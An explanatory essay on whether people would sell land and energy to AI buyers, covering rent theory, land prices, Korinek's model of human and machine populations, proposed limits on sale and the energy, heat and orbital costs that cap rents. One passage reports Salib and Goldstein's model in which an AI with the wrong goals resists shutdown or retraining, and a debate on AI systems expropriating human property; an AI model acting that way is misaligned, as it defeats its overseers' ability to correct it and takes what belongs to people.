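# Whether people would sell the Earth to AI buyers: rising land and energy rents and limits on sale

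## Rent, land prices and the difference between sale and seizure

People own all the land that anyone owns today, directly or through companies and states. If AI systems, or firms they run, could own property too, they would want sites for computers and power plants, and they could buy them. If they kept buying land for generations, people could end up owning very little of the planet even though nobody had stolen or conquered any of it. How likely that is depends first on how land earns money and how that yearly income determines its sale price.

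Landowners in Mason County, Kentucky, have already faced this choice on a small scale. *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million* (Gioino, 2026) reports that an unnamed company, described only as a major AI firm, approached dozens of them about a data centre. It offered Ida Huddleston about $60,000 an acre for 71 acres and her daughter, Delsia Bare, $48,000 an acre for 463. Farmland in the county sells for roughly $6,000 an acre. Both women refused, and the company assembled its site from the land of other owners who agreed to sell.

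Such land earns little as farmland. The US Department of Agriculture's *Cash Rents County Estimates* (2024) lists annual rents of $37.50 an acre for pasture in Mason County and $171 an acre for unirrigated cropland across Kentucky. Huddleston's offer equals about 350 years of cropland rent, and the ordinary price of $6,000 equals 35 years. The explanation for the smaller multiple also explains most of the larger one.

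### Economic rent

Economic rent is narrower than rent in the everyday sense, which is whatever a tenant pays. It is the part of the yearly payment for using a fixed factor that exceeds what it takes to keep the factor in use. A fixed factor is an input to production that nobody can make more of, such as land area or the sunlight that falls on it. The economist David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), kept the word "rent" for what a farmer pays to use "the original and indestructible powers of the soil", and complained that people confused it with the return on capital, such as barns and fences. Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, described landowners as people whose consent production requires, because they control something "which neither they nor any one else have produced", and rent is the price of that consent.

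Ricardo's theory of rent explains how high the price of using land can go. While good land is still free, no farmer will pay for any. Once the best land has owners and newcomers have to farm worse land, a farmer will pay up to the extra amount a good field yields over the worse one. The rent of a site therefore equals its advantage over the best site still available for free, which economists call the margin.

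Distance lowers rent in the same way as poor soil. Suppose identical fields surround a single market town. An acre's crop sells in town for $500 and costs $300 to grow, counting the farmer's own wage and a normal return on equipment. Hauling it costs $10 a mile. At twenty miles, haulage uses up the whole $200 surplus, so nobody pays for land there. At ten miles, $100 remains, and farmers competing for the field will bid all of it to the landlord. If the town grows until it needs food from thirty miles away, the crop has to sell for $600 before anyone will farm that far out, and rent rises on every nearer field.

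| Distance from town | Yearly rent per acre, crop at $500 | Yearly rent per acre, crop at $600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 miles | $200 | $300 |
| 10 miles | $100 | $200 |
| 20 miles | $0 | $100 |
| 30 miles | not farmed | $0 |

These owners did nothing to earn the extra $100, which came from other people wanting more land. Machines could add to demand in the same way, and the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have modelled people and machines competing for a fixed factor. A field can also have a different rent for each use. If land that is mediocre for cattle lies close to a power line, a data-centre developer will outbid any grazier for it.

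### From rent to price

Whoever buys land buys the rent of every future year. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because a dollar now could earn interest in the meantime. A buyer facing an interest rate r therefore divides next year's rent by 1 + r, the following year's by (1 + r)², and so on. If the first year's rent is R, and rent grows at a rate g each year, the sum is

P = R/(1 + r) + R(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + R(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = R/(r − g)

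P is the capitalised price, the present value of all the rents that buyers expect. The formula works only while r is larger than g, because otherwise the sum grows without limit.

Real farmland gives plausible numbers when one works backwards from price and rent to r − g. Kentucky cropland averaged $6,220 an acre in 2024, according to USDA's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026). With rent at $171, r − g was about 2.7 per cent. For the whole United States in 2026, USDA's $6,020 an acre and the $160 rent given in Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 Per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026) imply the same figure. In Indiana, Kuethe (2026), in *Indiana’s Farmland Market Holds Steady as Regions Swap Places*, put rent at 2.0 to 2.3 per cent of land value, depending on the quality of the soil. So a price of 35 years' rent is nothing strange. If buyers could earn 5 per cent elsewhere, it means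 they expect rents to rise by a little over 2 per cent a year. (Some of that price is really a bet on houses or factories, so the figure for farming alone would be somewhat different.)

The expected growth rate of rent has a large and immediate effect on the price of land. Suppose an acre rents for $160 a year and r is 5 per cent. Buyers will pay about $5,300 if they expect rent to grow by 2 per cent a year, $8,000 if they expect 3 per cent, and $16,000 if they expect 4 per cent. The price can therefore triple before the rent rises at all, purely because buyers expect faster growth. Two well-informed buyers can also disagree widely about what an acre is worth, since raising the forecast from 3 to 4 per cent doubles the price.

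Something like this already happens around Kentucky's cities. For the *Kentucky ANR Agent Land Value and Cash Rent Survey*, Halich and Keene collected estimates from county farm agents in January 2025. Around Louisville, cropland averaged $8,700 an acre and good ground rented for $180. In one western part of the state, cropland at nearly the same price, $8,500, rented for $230. Halich and Keene attribute this to development value pushing up land prices near the cities while cash rents still follow what the land can grow. Agents in only 70 of 120 counties answered, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. Kuethe's Indiana figures are consistent with this explanation. Land moving out of farming averaged $27,260 an acre, against $12,121 for average farmland, though the higher figure combines land for housing, shops and industry.

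The Mason County offer of $60,000 an acre equals about 350 years' farm rent. With r − g at 2.7 per cent, that price corresponds to a yearly rent of about $1,600, more than nine times what a Kentucky farmer pays. Farm rent could justify the price only if it grew at very nearly the rate of interest for ever, which is hard to believe, so most of the offer must come from a higher R, the rent of a different and more profitable use. AI buyers might raise both R and expected g, by having a better use for the site today and by expecting demand for sites to keep climbing. But an economy growing fast enough to push up g would probably push up r as well, since money would have better uses everywhere, so the gap between them might not shrink.

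An owner who sells at price P receives payment now for all the rent growth that buyers expect. If rents then grow faster than expected, the buyer keeps the extra income.

### Four ways to lose land

Nothing described so far requires the owner to be willing. Land can change owners in four ways, which differ in who decides and who gets paid.

In a seizure, someone takes the land by force or decree and pays nothing. In a forced purchase, the state compels the transfer and pays compensation, whether or not the owner would have accepted the amount. Americans call this power eminent domain. In a sale under pressure of debt or tax, the owner agrees to sell, but only because they have no other way to pay a bill that is due. In a willing sale, the owner could have kept the land indefinitely but preferred the money.

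In practice, sale and seizure can be hard to tell apart. Bare was briefly under contract to sell, and told reporters she had signed partly out of fear, because the company might invoke eminent domain and the developers pressing her would not identify themselves. Had she gone through with it, the county's records would have shown an ordinary sale. Debt makes the distinction harder still. Ma (2026), in *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers*, noted that US farm bankruptcies had soared in 2025 amid high costs and low crop prices. The farmer in that story conceded that other families could not turn down such money.

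Rising land prices can create pressure to sell. Suppose a county taxes land at 1 per cent of its market value. The tax on an acre worth $6,000 is $60, which a cropland rent of $171 covers. If developers' bids raise the acre's value to $60,000, the tax rises to $600, and a family that only wants to keep farming can no longer afford to. American states commonly prevent this by taxing farmland on its value as a farm. Without such a rule, or if it lapses, an owner who has refused every offer may eventually have to accept one.

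### Whether AI buyers would pay at all

People can sell the Earth to AI buyers only if AI systems or AI-run firms can own property and make contracts, and if they respect the titles people already hold. Under present law, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. But corporations can already own land, and a corporation that leaves its decisions to AI could buy a good deal of it before any legislature granted rights to the AI itself.

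The second assumption, that an AI system able to take land would pay for it instead, is more contentious. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Salib and Goldstein, addresses it with game theory. In their model of today's law, a company that finds its AI system pursuing the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has reason to resist because either would defeat its goals. Each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A single peace contract would not help, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, hold property and sue for damage. People might then, for example, trade computing power for a cancer cure. Each trade would make both sides a little richer, and the total value of future trades would exceed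 anything either side could take by force.

That argument depends on people having something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think they will, for longer than many expect. Even if AI systems were better at every job, their time might be so valuable that they would gain by hiring people for the less valuable work. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply returned to whether people would keep an advantage in producing some goods. That addresses whether people would have work, but they could keep their jobs and still sell their land.

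Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI labs, makes an argument that doesn't depend on humans having jobs. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that once expropriation becomes normal, everyone who holds property fears being next. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*), he applied this to people who produce nothing and live off what they own. If some AI systems are more capable than others, the weaker ones can see that better models will one day make them useless too, leaving them with savings and no work, like the humans. They therefore have good reason to oppose a rule that useless owners lose their property. The strongest systems may have nothing to fear for themselves, but they would still rather not frighten the weaker ones they employ.

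Assadi's main historical example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Russia was also fighting a civil war and the people who lost their property included those who ran the farms and factories.

Filan objects on that point, arguing that property rights are useful because they let productive people plan and invest. If people no longer produce anything, protecting their property gains the AI economy very little, and an obvious rule would be to protect only the property of those who still do useful work. Assadi replies that no AI system could be sure of remaining useful enough to keep its own property under that rule. That reply depends on AI progress continuing long after AI has overtaken people, which Filan found plausible. Assadi concedes, however, that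 a single dominant AI that could do everything it needed by itself would have nobody to reassure and could expropriate everyone else.

So it is reasonable, though far from safe, to assume that human titles will be respected, and the assumption is shakiest for owners who live on rent alone. Respect for titles would not by itself keep land in human hands, and Assadi does not suppose that it would. Assadi expects AI systems to control most property more or less whatever the law says, because they will earn more than people and invest what they earn. Even Assadi's example of a sensible alternative to conquest has the original owners losing most of their land. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American tribes to take up modern farming, which on Assadi's account would have needed perhaps a tenth of their territory, and to trade most of the rest for ploughs and training. Andrew Jackson later took the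 land by force. Assadi calls Jefferson's plan a "semi-coerced sale" and defends it as economically rational, without calling it just. Secure title would have protected the tribes from Jackson. Whether people would sell the Earth is a question about owners who have that protection and are free to refuse, but whose buyers can keep raising the offer.

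## A model of people and machines competing for land

How long buyers can keep raising their offers depends on how many buyers there are and what they earn from the land. Anton Korinek reduced that competition to one equation in a set of conference slides, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia and, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), also leads research on transformative AI at the AI company Anthropic.

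Malthus, named in the title, argued in 1798 that population grows until resources run short. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the economy Malthus had in mind as one where land was scarce but labour was not, because people could have more children. Each extra worker on the same fields added less output than the one before, and the population grew until the last worker produced just enough to live on. The 2018 model adds machines to that economy.

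### Rents and wages when machines multiply

Korinek treats people and machines alike, whereas economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as equipment. Both supply labour, and both absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* quotes Korinek's comparison of people eating food with machines drawing electricity. A "machine" can also be a company, and Korinek sees large technology firms, which accumulate resources under weak shareholder control, as early examples. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, applied this approach to the American national accounts, counting investment as absorption by machines. In 2018 household consumption took 68 per cent of output and investment took 18 per cent.

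In the simplest version, people and machines produce a single good:

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Y is output and T is the fixed factor, land or energy. L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m measure how much work each person or machine does. The sum in the brackets is effective labour, E. α, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much land matters. If α is 0.3, doubling labour on the same land raises output by only 62 per cent, because each unit of labour has half as much land.

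Rent and wages follow from asking what one more unit of each input would add. One more unit of land adds αY/T to output, and users competing for land will bid its rent up to that amount. All T units together therefore earn αY. One more person adds

w = (1−α) A_h (T/E)^α

which is the human wage. It falls whenever E rises and T does not, whether the extra labour comes from people or machines.

Suppose α is 0.3, T is 1, and people supply one unit of labour before there are any machines. Machines then raise effective labour to 1,000, while the number of people and their skills stay the same.

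| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effective labour | 1 | 1,000 |
| Output | 1 | 125.9 |
| Rent on all land | 0.3 | 37.8 |
| Wages of all people | 0.7 | 0.088 |
| Earnings of all machines | 0 | 88.0 |

Rent rises about 126-fold and the human wage falls to about an eighth. The effect on a person depends almost entirely on whether they own land. If everyone owned an equal share, the average income would rise from 1 to nearly 38, with hardly any of it from work. Even a person with one-fortieth of an equal share would earn slightly more than the old average. Someone with no land could buy an eighth as many goods as before and, because rent has risen too, could rent only a thousandth as much land.

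### The frontier of human and machine populations

So far the machines have simply appeared. Korinek's next step is to ask how many people and machines the same land can support indefinitely. Each person needs a certain amount of output, s_h, for the human population to hold steady, and each machine needs s_m. In a steady state these needs use up all of output:

s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y

Korinek calls the best attainable combinations of L_h and L_m the Malthusian frontier. One end has the most people the land can support, and the other has the most machines.

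Machines that do enough work for their upkeep produce a surplus that can support more people than the land could without them. In an economy without machines, people live on both wages and rent, so with α at 0.3 the wage alone covers 70 per cent of a person's upkeep. A machine that owns no land has to cover all its upkeep from its wage. It produces more than it uses only if it does more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much work as a person for the same upkeep. Korinek's general condition is (1−α)A_m/s_m > A_h/s_h. Keeping machines that fall below this threshold reduces the number of people the land can support.

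Who receives that surplus depends on who owns T. As an illustration, let a machine do twice a person's work for the same upkeep, and choose units so that the land would support a human population of 1 without machines. Solving the model for different divisions of the land gives these steady states:

| Land that people own | People | Machines | Human wage as a share of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, and no machines exist | 1.00 | 0 | 70% |
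| All | 1.32 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Half | 0.92 | 2.77 | 40% |
| None | 0 | 5.04 | 35% |

When people own all the land, they collect all the rent and each machine earns exactly its upkeep. Korinek remarks that one could equally describe such machines as property or as "emancipated but broke". When people own half the land, the land supports fewer people than it did before machines existed. When they own none, their wage covers about a third of what they need, and the population dies out. This can happen without anyone attacking them, and production continues without human customers because machines buy each other's output.

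The September 2018 version, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018), renames the curve the absorption frontier and lists what could move an economy along it. Within a system of property rights, machines could start out with assets or accumulate them by being more productive or more patient than people. Outside such a system, they could outwit people or use force.

### When human numbers do not shrink

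Korinek then lets machines keep improving without limit and allows for many goods instead of one. The human wage and the human population both shrink towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

1. People stay at their end of the frontier, which Korinek glosses as machines having no property rights.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into the goods people consume.
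3. Human labour is essential for making something that machines cannot do without.

The condition about fixed factors would hold if, for example, machines used only desert and people used only farmland. It fails as soon as a field earns more under solar panels than under wheat. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which this leads region after region to give up farming to make room for machine infrastructure, until most people starve. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is, but the mechanism is the same one that led a developer to outbid farmers in Mason County.

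The condition about property seems stricter than it needs to be. Korinek gives no proof of the proposition in the slides, and the one-good example suggests that people could let machines own a great deal of land and still do well. After the thousandfold growth in effective labour, 1 per cent of the land earns rent of 0.38, which is more than all the land earned before. If people kept that 1 per cent permanently while machines kept improving, their rent would keep growing and could support a growing population. In this example, human numbers shrink towards zero only if people keep selling land, and do so quickly enough that their share of it falls faster than output rises.

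### Why people would sell, and the proposed reservation

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, by Korinek and the Nobel laureate economist Joseph Stiglitz (2017), gives reasons to think that people would sell the Earth to AI buyers. Its last section considers what happens if people cannot keep ownership of highly intelligent machines, which then act for themselves.

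Korinek and Stiglitz expect trade with the machines to make humanity as a whole richer in the early years, because the machines mostly need things that few people care about, such as silicon. People who have something the machines need, including programming skill, do especially well. But the machine population can grow much faster than the human one, since the biology of raising a child changes very little while the cost of computing power has been halving roughly every two years. As machines multiply, they compete with people for land and energy, and the prices of both rise until ordinary people cannot afford them.

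They think the human population could shrink without famine if more and more people decided that space and education were too expensive for them to have enough children to replace themselves.

People do begin with the advantage of already owning some of the scarce factors. If the law stopped them from transferring these, they could keep using them however high prices rose, much as a homeowner can ignore rising rents. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a human "reservation" in a world that AI dominates. They think it may require a legal limit on sales to AI buyers, because owners would be tempted to sell. People may be less patient than the machines, and so place less value on income far in the future. The machines may also earn more from the same land than any person could, and so be willing to outbid any human buyer.

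Higher earnings explain why an owner would let a machine use the land, but they don't fully explain why the owner would sell it, because the owner could lease it and collect the higher rent every year. In Korinek's model, land earns αY whoever owns it. A sale is better than a lease only if the buyer values future rents more highly than the owner does, or if leasing is impractical. For example, a company might be unwilling to build a power station on land it could lose. Impatience therefore seems the more important of Korinek and Stiglitz's two reasons, and its effects build up over generations.

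A ban on sale works for land because using land doesn't use it up. Since energy does get used up, Korinek and Stiglitz propose giving people permanent usage rights to a certain flow of it. As an alternative to both, they suggest paying people an equivalent income, adjusted regularly to keep pace with the prices of the scarce factors. They add in a footnote that all of this assumes the machines don't use their powers to cancel the rights, the same assumption Assadi and Filan argued over.

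An income indexed to ordinary consumer prices could keep people well fed while they lost nearly all access to land. In the worked example, restoring every worker's income to its old level of 0.7 would take only 1.6 per cent of the new rent. That income would buy as many goods as before but rent less than a hundredth as much land. An income that always let each person rent a tenth of an equal share of the land would take 10 per cent of all rent and, at the new prices, be worth more than five times the old wage.

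### People who own no land

A ban on selling land does not directly help people who own none. Korinek and Stiglitz show that such people could lose out even if machines did not affect their wages. If jobs are in a city's center, rich owners can take the best sites there while everyone else moves further out and commutes longer.

Korinek and Stiglitz do not say whether landowners inside a reservation could lease to machines. If they could, tenants would have to match what machines would pay, and people without land would be no better off. Suppose instead that the law sets aside a tenth of the land and keeps machines from using it or working on it, while the machines of the earlier example work the rest. If everyone works inside the reservation, the wage there is 0.35, which is half the original wage but four times what people would earn competing with the machines. Landowners inside would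 collect about 1.5 per unit of land while machines outside were paying about 40, so they would have a strong reason to campaign for an end to the rule.

A tax on land rent avoids this conflict, because it can fund an income for landless people whoever owns the land. Taxing wages or profits can discourage work or investment, but taxing land does not reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that governments can compensate workers and leave everyone better off as long as they can tax such rents. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) adds that owners cannot move land abroad to escape the tax, and makes a similar case for taxing energy.

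Korinek and Lockwood (2026) develop this idea further in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They model an economy in which human labour no longer matters and output depends only on a fixed factor and capital such as robots. If the government can't raise enough from taxes on consumption, they recommend raising the tax on the fixed factor until people who own more of it are no longer systematically better off. They expect radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and rare earth deposits to join land as fixed factors. They acknowledge that governments today use such taxes much less than economists recommend, partly because it is hard to separate pure rent from the return on improvements and partly because of politics.

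Later in the same paper, Korinek and Lockwood consider an AI entity that owns all the capital and spends part of the output on its own goals. People live entirely on the tax the government collects from it. The best tax rate in their basic case equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 per cent, because a higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. This model has no land, and their model with a fixed factor has only human owners. Neither model covers AI owners buying land from people, so the 2018 model is still the closer guide to such sales.

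### Are people and machines interchangeable?

The equation adds human and machine labour together, so enough machines can replace any person at any job. As long as some tasks still need people, automation can raise wages instead. In a recent lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek showed a simulation in which workers received nearly all the early gains from automation, because machines made the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages collapsed only after machines had taken over about 80 per cent of tasks.

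Korinek's newest forecasts stop well short of such a collapse. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent by 2030, but output is 32.4 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, stresses that total labour income is therefore almost unchanged. The eightfold fall in wages would come later, if at all.

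Some work might stay human because customers want it to. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 about an experiment in which people offered noticeably more for a one-off art print made by a person than for one made by an AI. The premium shrank when the print was one of 500, apparently because buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, replied that machines will also keep inventing new things to buy. A medieval Mongolian might have expected people to run out of uses for horses and yogurt and spend all their extra wealth on singers, but singers still take a negligible share of spending. Imas said economists don't yet have the data to settle this.

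Even if Imas is right, demand for human company would not satisfy Korinek's condition that human labour be essential to machines, since only people care whether a human serves them. Such work could still provide a living for people without land, as long as their customers have money to spend. In Korinek's model, those customers are mainly landowners. If the landowners sold their land to machines and their families eventually spent the proceeds, demand for human company would shrink with their wealth.

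Salib and Goldstein use the theory of comparative advantage to argue that people would still have work to trade. In AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek answers that the theory predicts only that some exchange will benefit both sides, not that people will earn enough from it to live on.

### Would machines keep multiplying?

In the model, the machine population grows whenever machines earn more than their upkeep. A company that adds servers as long as they cover their costs would produce the same growth, even if the machines didn't want offspring. In a survey of research on economies of AI agents, Hadfield and Koh (2025) discuss a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more copies of itself, so machine population growth competes directly with human consumption.

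Machines may also need people in ways that Korinek leaves out. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that rely on people to restore them after shocks. If the human capacity to do this is fixed, each system's share of it shrinks as more systems are added. The number of AI systems can then keep growing only if they can recover and copy themselves fast enough without help. Until they can, the supply of human help limits how many machines can bid for land.

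The assumption about human numbers is weaker. In Korinek's 2019 version, the population grows, and shrinks only when people cannot afford subsistence. Korinek intends this mainly to describe poor countries. In rich countries birth rates depend much more on choice, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge. The populations in the frontier table are therefore best read as the number of people the land could support, not as a forecast.

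### Is land the factor that runs short?

The effect on wages depends heavily on α. Land was far more valuable in relative terms before the Industrial Revolution than it is today, as Korinek notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, so 0.3 may be too high for a modern economy. With α at 0.05, the same thousandfold increase in effective labour cuts the human wage by only 29 per cent, while rent rises about 700-fold. A person living on wages could buy about 71 per cent as many goods as before, but could rent only a thousandth as much land. Landless workers therefore become poor in goods only if land is important in production, but they lose access to land even when α is small, as long as machines want the same land and have nowhere else to go.

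That proviso may not hold. In the lecture, Korinek said that once machines relieve the shortage of labour, it is unclear what will limit growth next. It might be energy or rare earths, but Korinek saw no obvious candidate. Some apparent bottlenecks will also prove temporary. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a fixed stock of computing hardware earns lasting rent only if demand keeps pressing against its processing capacity. In the same paper, rising rents depend on whether automation frees up resources that buyers then spend bidding for fixed goods, so cheap machine labour doesn't automatically raise every rent.

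Scarcity also gives inventors a reason to economise on land. Korinek and Stiglitz consider the case where other inputs are poor substitutes for land, so that land's share of income rises as the number of machines grows. In the long run, all technical progress would then go into getting more out of each acre, and the speed of that progress would set the economy's growth rate. They also note that humanity uses only about 0.1 per cent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, so machines could expand a long way before that supply ran out.

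## What sets and limits the rent AI buyers would pay

That figure of 0.1 per cent is too high. The Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use roughly 20 terawatts of energy of all kinds, which is 0.011 per cent. Even as a share of the sunlight that reaches the ground on land, about 30,000 terawatts, it is only 0.07 per cent. Machines could therefore increase their energy use more than Korinek and Stiglitz implied, but they could start bidding for farmland long before they used all the available sunlight. Their bids would depend on how much a piece of ground can earn from its sunlight and how cheaply they could get the same energy elsewhere.

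### The energy from one hectare

Take a hectare, which is 10,000 square metres or about 2.5 acres, in a place where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day, night and the seasons. Cover half of it with solar panels that turn 25 per cent of the light into electricity. The average output is

10,000 m² × 0.5 × 200 W/m² × 0.25 = 250 kW

Over a year that comes to 2.19 million kilowatt-hours (kWh). For every cent per kWh left over after paying for the equipment, the hectare earns about $21,900 a year. American cropland rents for $160 an acre, as Farm Policy News reported, or about $395 a hectare. One cent per kWh therefore earns about 55 times the farm rent, and a developer could match a farmer's bid with less than a fiftieth of a cent per kWh. If buyers paid the same multiple of that income as they pay for farm rent, about 37 times the yearly amount, they would pay some $330,000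 an acre, compared with the $60,000 the Mason County developer offered.

Rent can come only from what is left of the electricity price after paying for things that people can make more of. Suppose power sells for 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the panels, batteries, wiring, upkeep and a normal return on the investment cost 5. A hectare then brings in $131,400 a year, of which $109,500 covers those costs. Developers competing for the site can offer its owner up to the remaining $21,900. If panel makers tried to take that money by raising their prices, other firms would build more panel factories, but nobody can respond to higher rents by making more land.

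The leftover cent would not last while suitable land is plentiful. Developers would keep putting panels on more fields, and the extra supply would lower the price of electricity until the surplus barely exceeded the rent a farmer pays. The surplus would last only if there were a shortage of land, or of land with a grid connection and permission to build.

Sunnier land would earn rent first, as more fertile soil does in Ricardo's theory. Suppose a desert hectare gets 250 watts of sunlight per square metre, and the same equipment costs $109,500 a year there as on an ordinary hectare. If power sells for 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, the ordinary hectare only just covers its costs and earns no rent. The desert hectare brings in about $136,900, so its owner could collect up to $27,400 a year in rent.

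AI buyers could afford far more than a cent in rent, and the rent stays low mainly because they have other options. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a market price of $2.40 an hour for renting one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. If each GPU draws 1.5 kW, including its share of the cooling and networking, customers pay $1.60 per kWh the computing uses. The same paper puts the cost of power for a site with 500,000 GPUs at 14.3 cents per kWh. Most of the difference goes to the chips and the buildings, so it isn't available to pay rent today. But if chips became very cheap and people and machines still wanted more computing than the available energy could supply, much of that money would go to whoever owned the energy.

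### More energy from the same ground, or from other sources

One option is to use less land. Covering the whole hectare with panels that are 50 per cent efficient would raise its output fourfold, to 1,000 kW. No technology could get more than 2,000 kW from local sunlight, eight times the original figure, because that is all the light that falls on the hectare.

Better panels could raise or lower rent. An owner who alone had them would earn more rent, but if everyone had them, there would be more electricity to sell and its price would fall. If output per hectare doubles everywhere and the surplus drops from 1 cent to 0.4 cents, rent falls from $21,900 to about $17,500. If the surplus drops only to 0.7 cents, rent rises to about $30,700. More efficient chips would have a similarly uncertain effect, since cheaper computing might lead people and machines to use much more of it.

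Buyers can also use energy sources that need hardly any land, such as natural gas. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, the cost of power depends mainly on the price of gas, and rises from 10.4 to 18.5 cents per kWh as gas goes from about $3 to $12.75 per million British thermal units. Suppose gas power costs 14.3 cents per kWh and solar equipment could deliver equally reliable power for 10 cents, before rent. No buyer would then pay more than 4.3 cents per kWh to use sunny land, or about $94,000 per hectare a year. But the supply of gas is limited, so heavy demand would enrich the owners of gas fields and gradually raise the maximum rent buyers would pay for land.

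Nuclear fuel would take much longer to run short. *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration for Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) compares small reactors with power from the Texas grid at 2023 prices. With mid-range assumptions about construction costs, two nuclear designs were 55 and 68 per cent more expensive than the grid, even after a tax credit and income from selling spare power. A gap of that size would still limit land rent fairly tightly. If solar equipment delivered steady power for 8 cents and reactors cost 55 per cent more, the ceiling on rent would be 4.4 cents, or about $96,000 a hectare.

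Both ceilings are over 200 times what a farmer pays. They would stop land prices from rising without limit, but they would still let AI buyers buy a farm from an owner willing to sell at 50 times its farm value.

### The heat the Earth can shed

Reactors could not replace sunny land indefinitely, because nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. The Earth loses heat by radiating it to space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. It absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface, and radiates roughly the same amount. Any extra heat warms the planet until it radiates that much more.

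Today's energy use of 20 terawatts adds only 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. A hundred times as much, from reactors or any other source that adds new heat, would add about 4 watts per square metre, close to the effect of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. The radiation law alone implies about 1°C of warming, which water vapour and melting ice would amplify to something like 3°C. At a thousand times today's energy use, the radiation law alone implies about 10°C.

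Solar power adds less heat than this, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. How much less depends on the colour of the ground. If panels reflect 8 per cent of the light and pale desert sand reflects 35 per cent, each square metre of panel absorbs 54 watts more than the sand did, while generating 50 watts of electricity. A desert solar farm therefore adds about as much heat in total as is released when its electricity is used. A reactor supplying the same electricity adds that heat plus the waste heat from the plant. Panels over dark forest or open water add very little heat.

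If solar panels covered half of every hectare of land on Earth, and each hectare produced 250 kW, the total would be about 3,700 terawatts, nearly 190 times what people use now. Heat could become a problem before machines ran out of land, especially if they built on deserts first to avoid farms.

A limit on total heat would restrict what buyers paid for land only if somebody enforced it. A firm that heats the planet by a millionth of a degree suffers almost none of the damage, so it would ignore that damage when bidding. If governments capped total heat and sold permits, the permits would be in fixed supply and earn a rent of their own. Some of the money that buyers would otherwise have offered landowners would go to those governments. Without a cap, owners who had refused every offer would still live with the heat from their neighbours' land.

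### The price of leaving the Earth

Computers in orbit would need no land and would radiate their heat straight into space. This alternative would limit rent on Earth. If a job costs $1 more in orbit than on the ground, before rent, a buyer will pay at most $1 in rent to do it on the ground.

The most useful cost estimates come from *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026), a report for the research organisation Forethought. It compares the cost of running one gigawatt of computing for five years on Earth and in orbit. On Earth, with a grid connection, the cost is $37.6 billion, including $25.6 billion for computing hardware. In orbit, the cost depends mostly on the launch price per kilogram. A gigawatt running continuously for five years uses 43.8 billion kWh, so the report's totals convert into an upper limit on the rent of the example hectare.

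| Launch price per kg | Cost in orbit | Extra cost over Earth | Ceiling per kWh | Ceiling on yearly rent per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $48.2 billion | $10.6 billion | 24 cents | $530,000 |
| $100 | $35.0 billion | −$2.6 billion | none needed | orbit is cheaper |
| $50 | $30.3 billion | −$7.3 billion | none needed | orbit is cheaper |

At $250 a kilogram, the ceiling is more than 1,300 times the rent of American cropland. But this ceiling comes from comparing orbit with a data centre connected to the grid, which is generous to a hectare of solar panels. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that an off-grid data centre with enough batteries for nights and bad weather would cost $42.5 billion. A data centre in orbit costs only $5.7 billion more than that, which lowers the ceiling to 13 cents, or about $285,000.

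Launches now cost around $1,500 a kilogram. Parrack and Moorhouse expect the price to reach $100 if SpaceX's Starship rocket can fly about ten times before it wears out. Solar panels in a suitable orbit also get almost constant sun. According to the online summary of *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space*, they produce three to five times as much electricity as the same panels at a good site on the ground. But nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit. Parrack and Moorhouse assume that 9 per cent of chips fail each year. At that rate, an orbital data centre would lose about 38 per cent of its computing capacity over five years.

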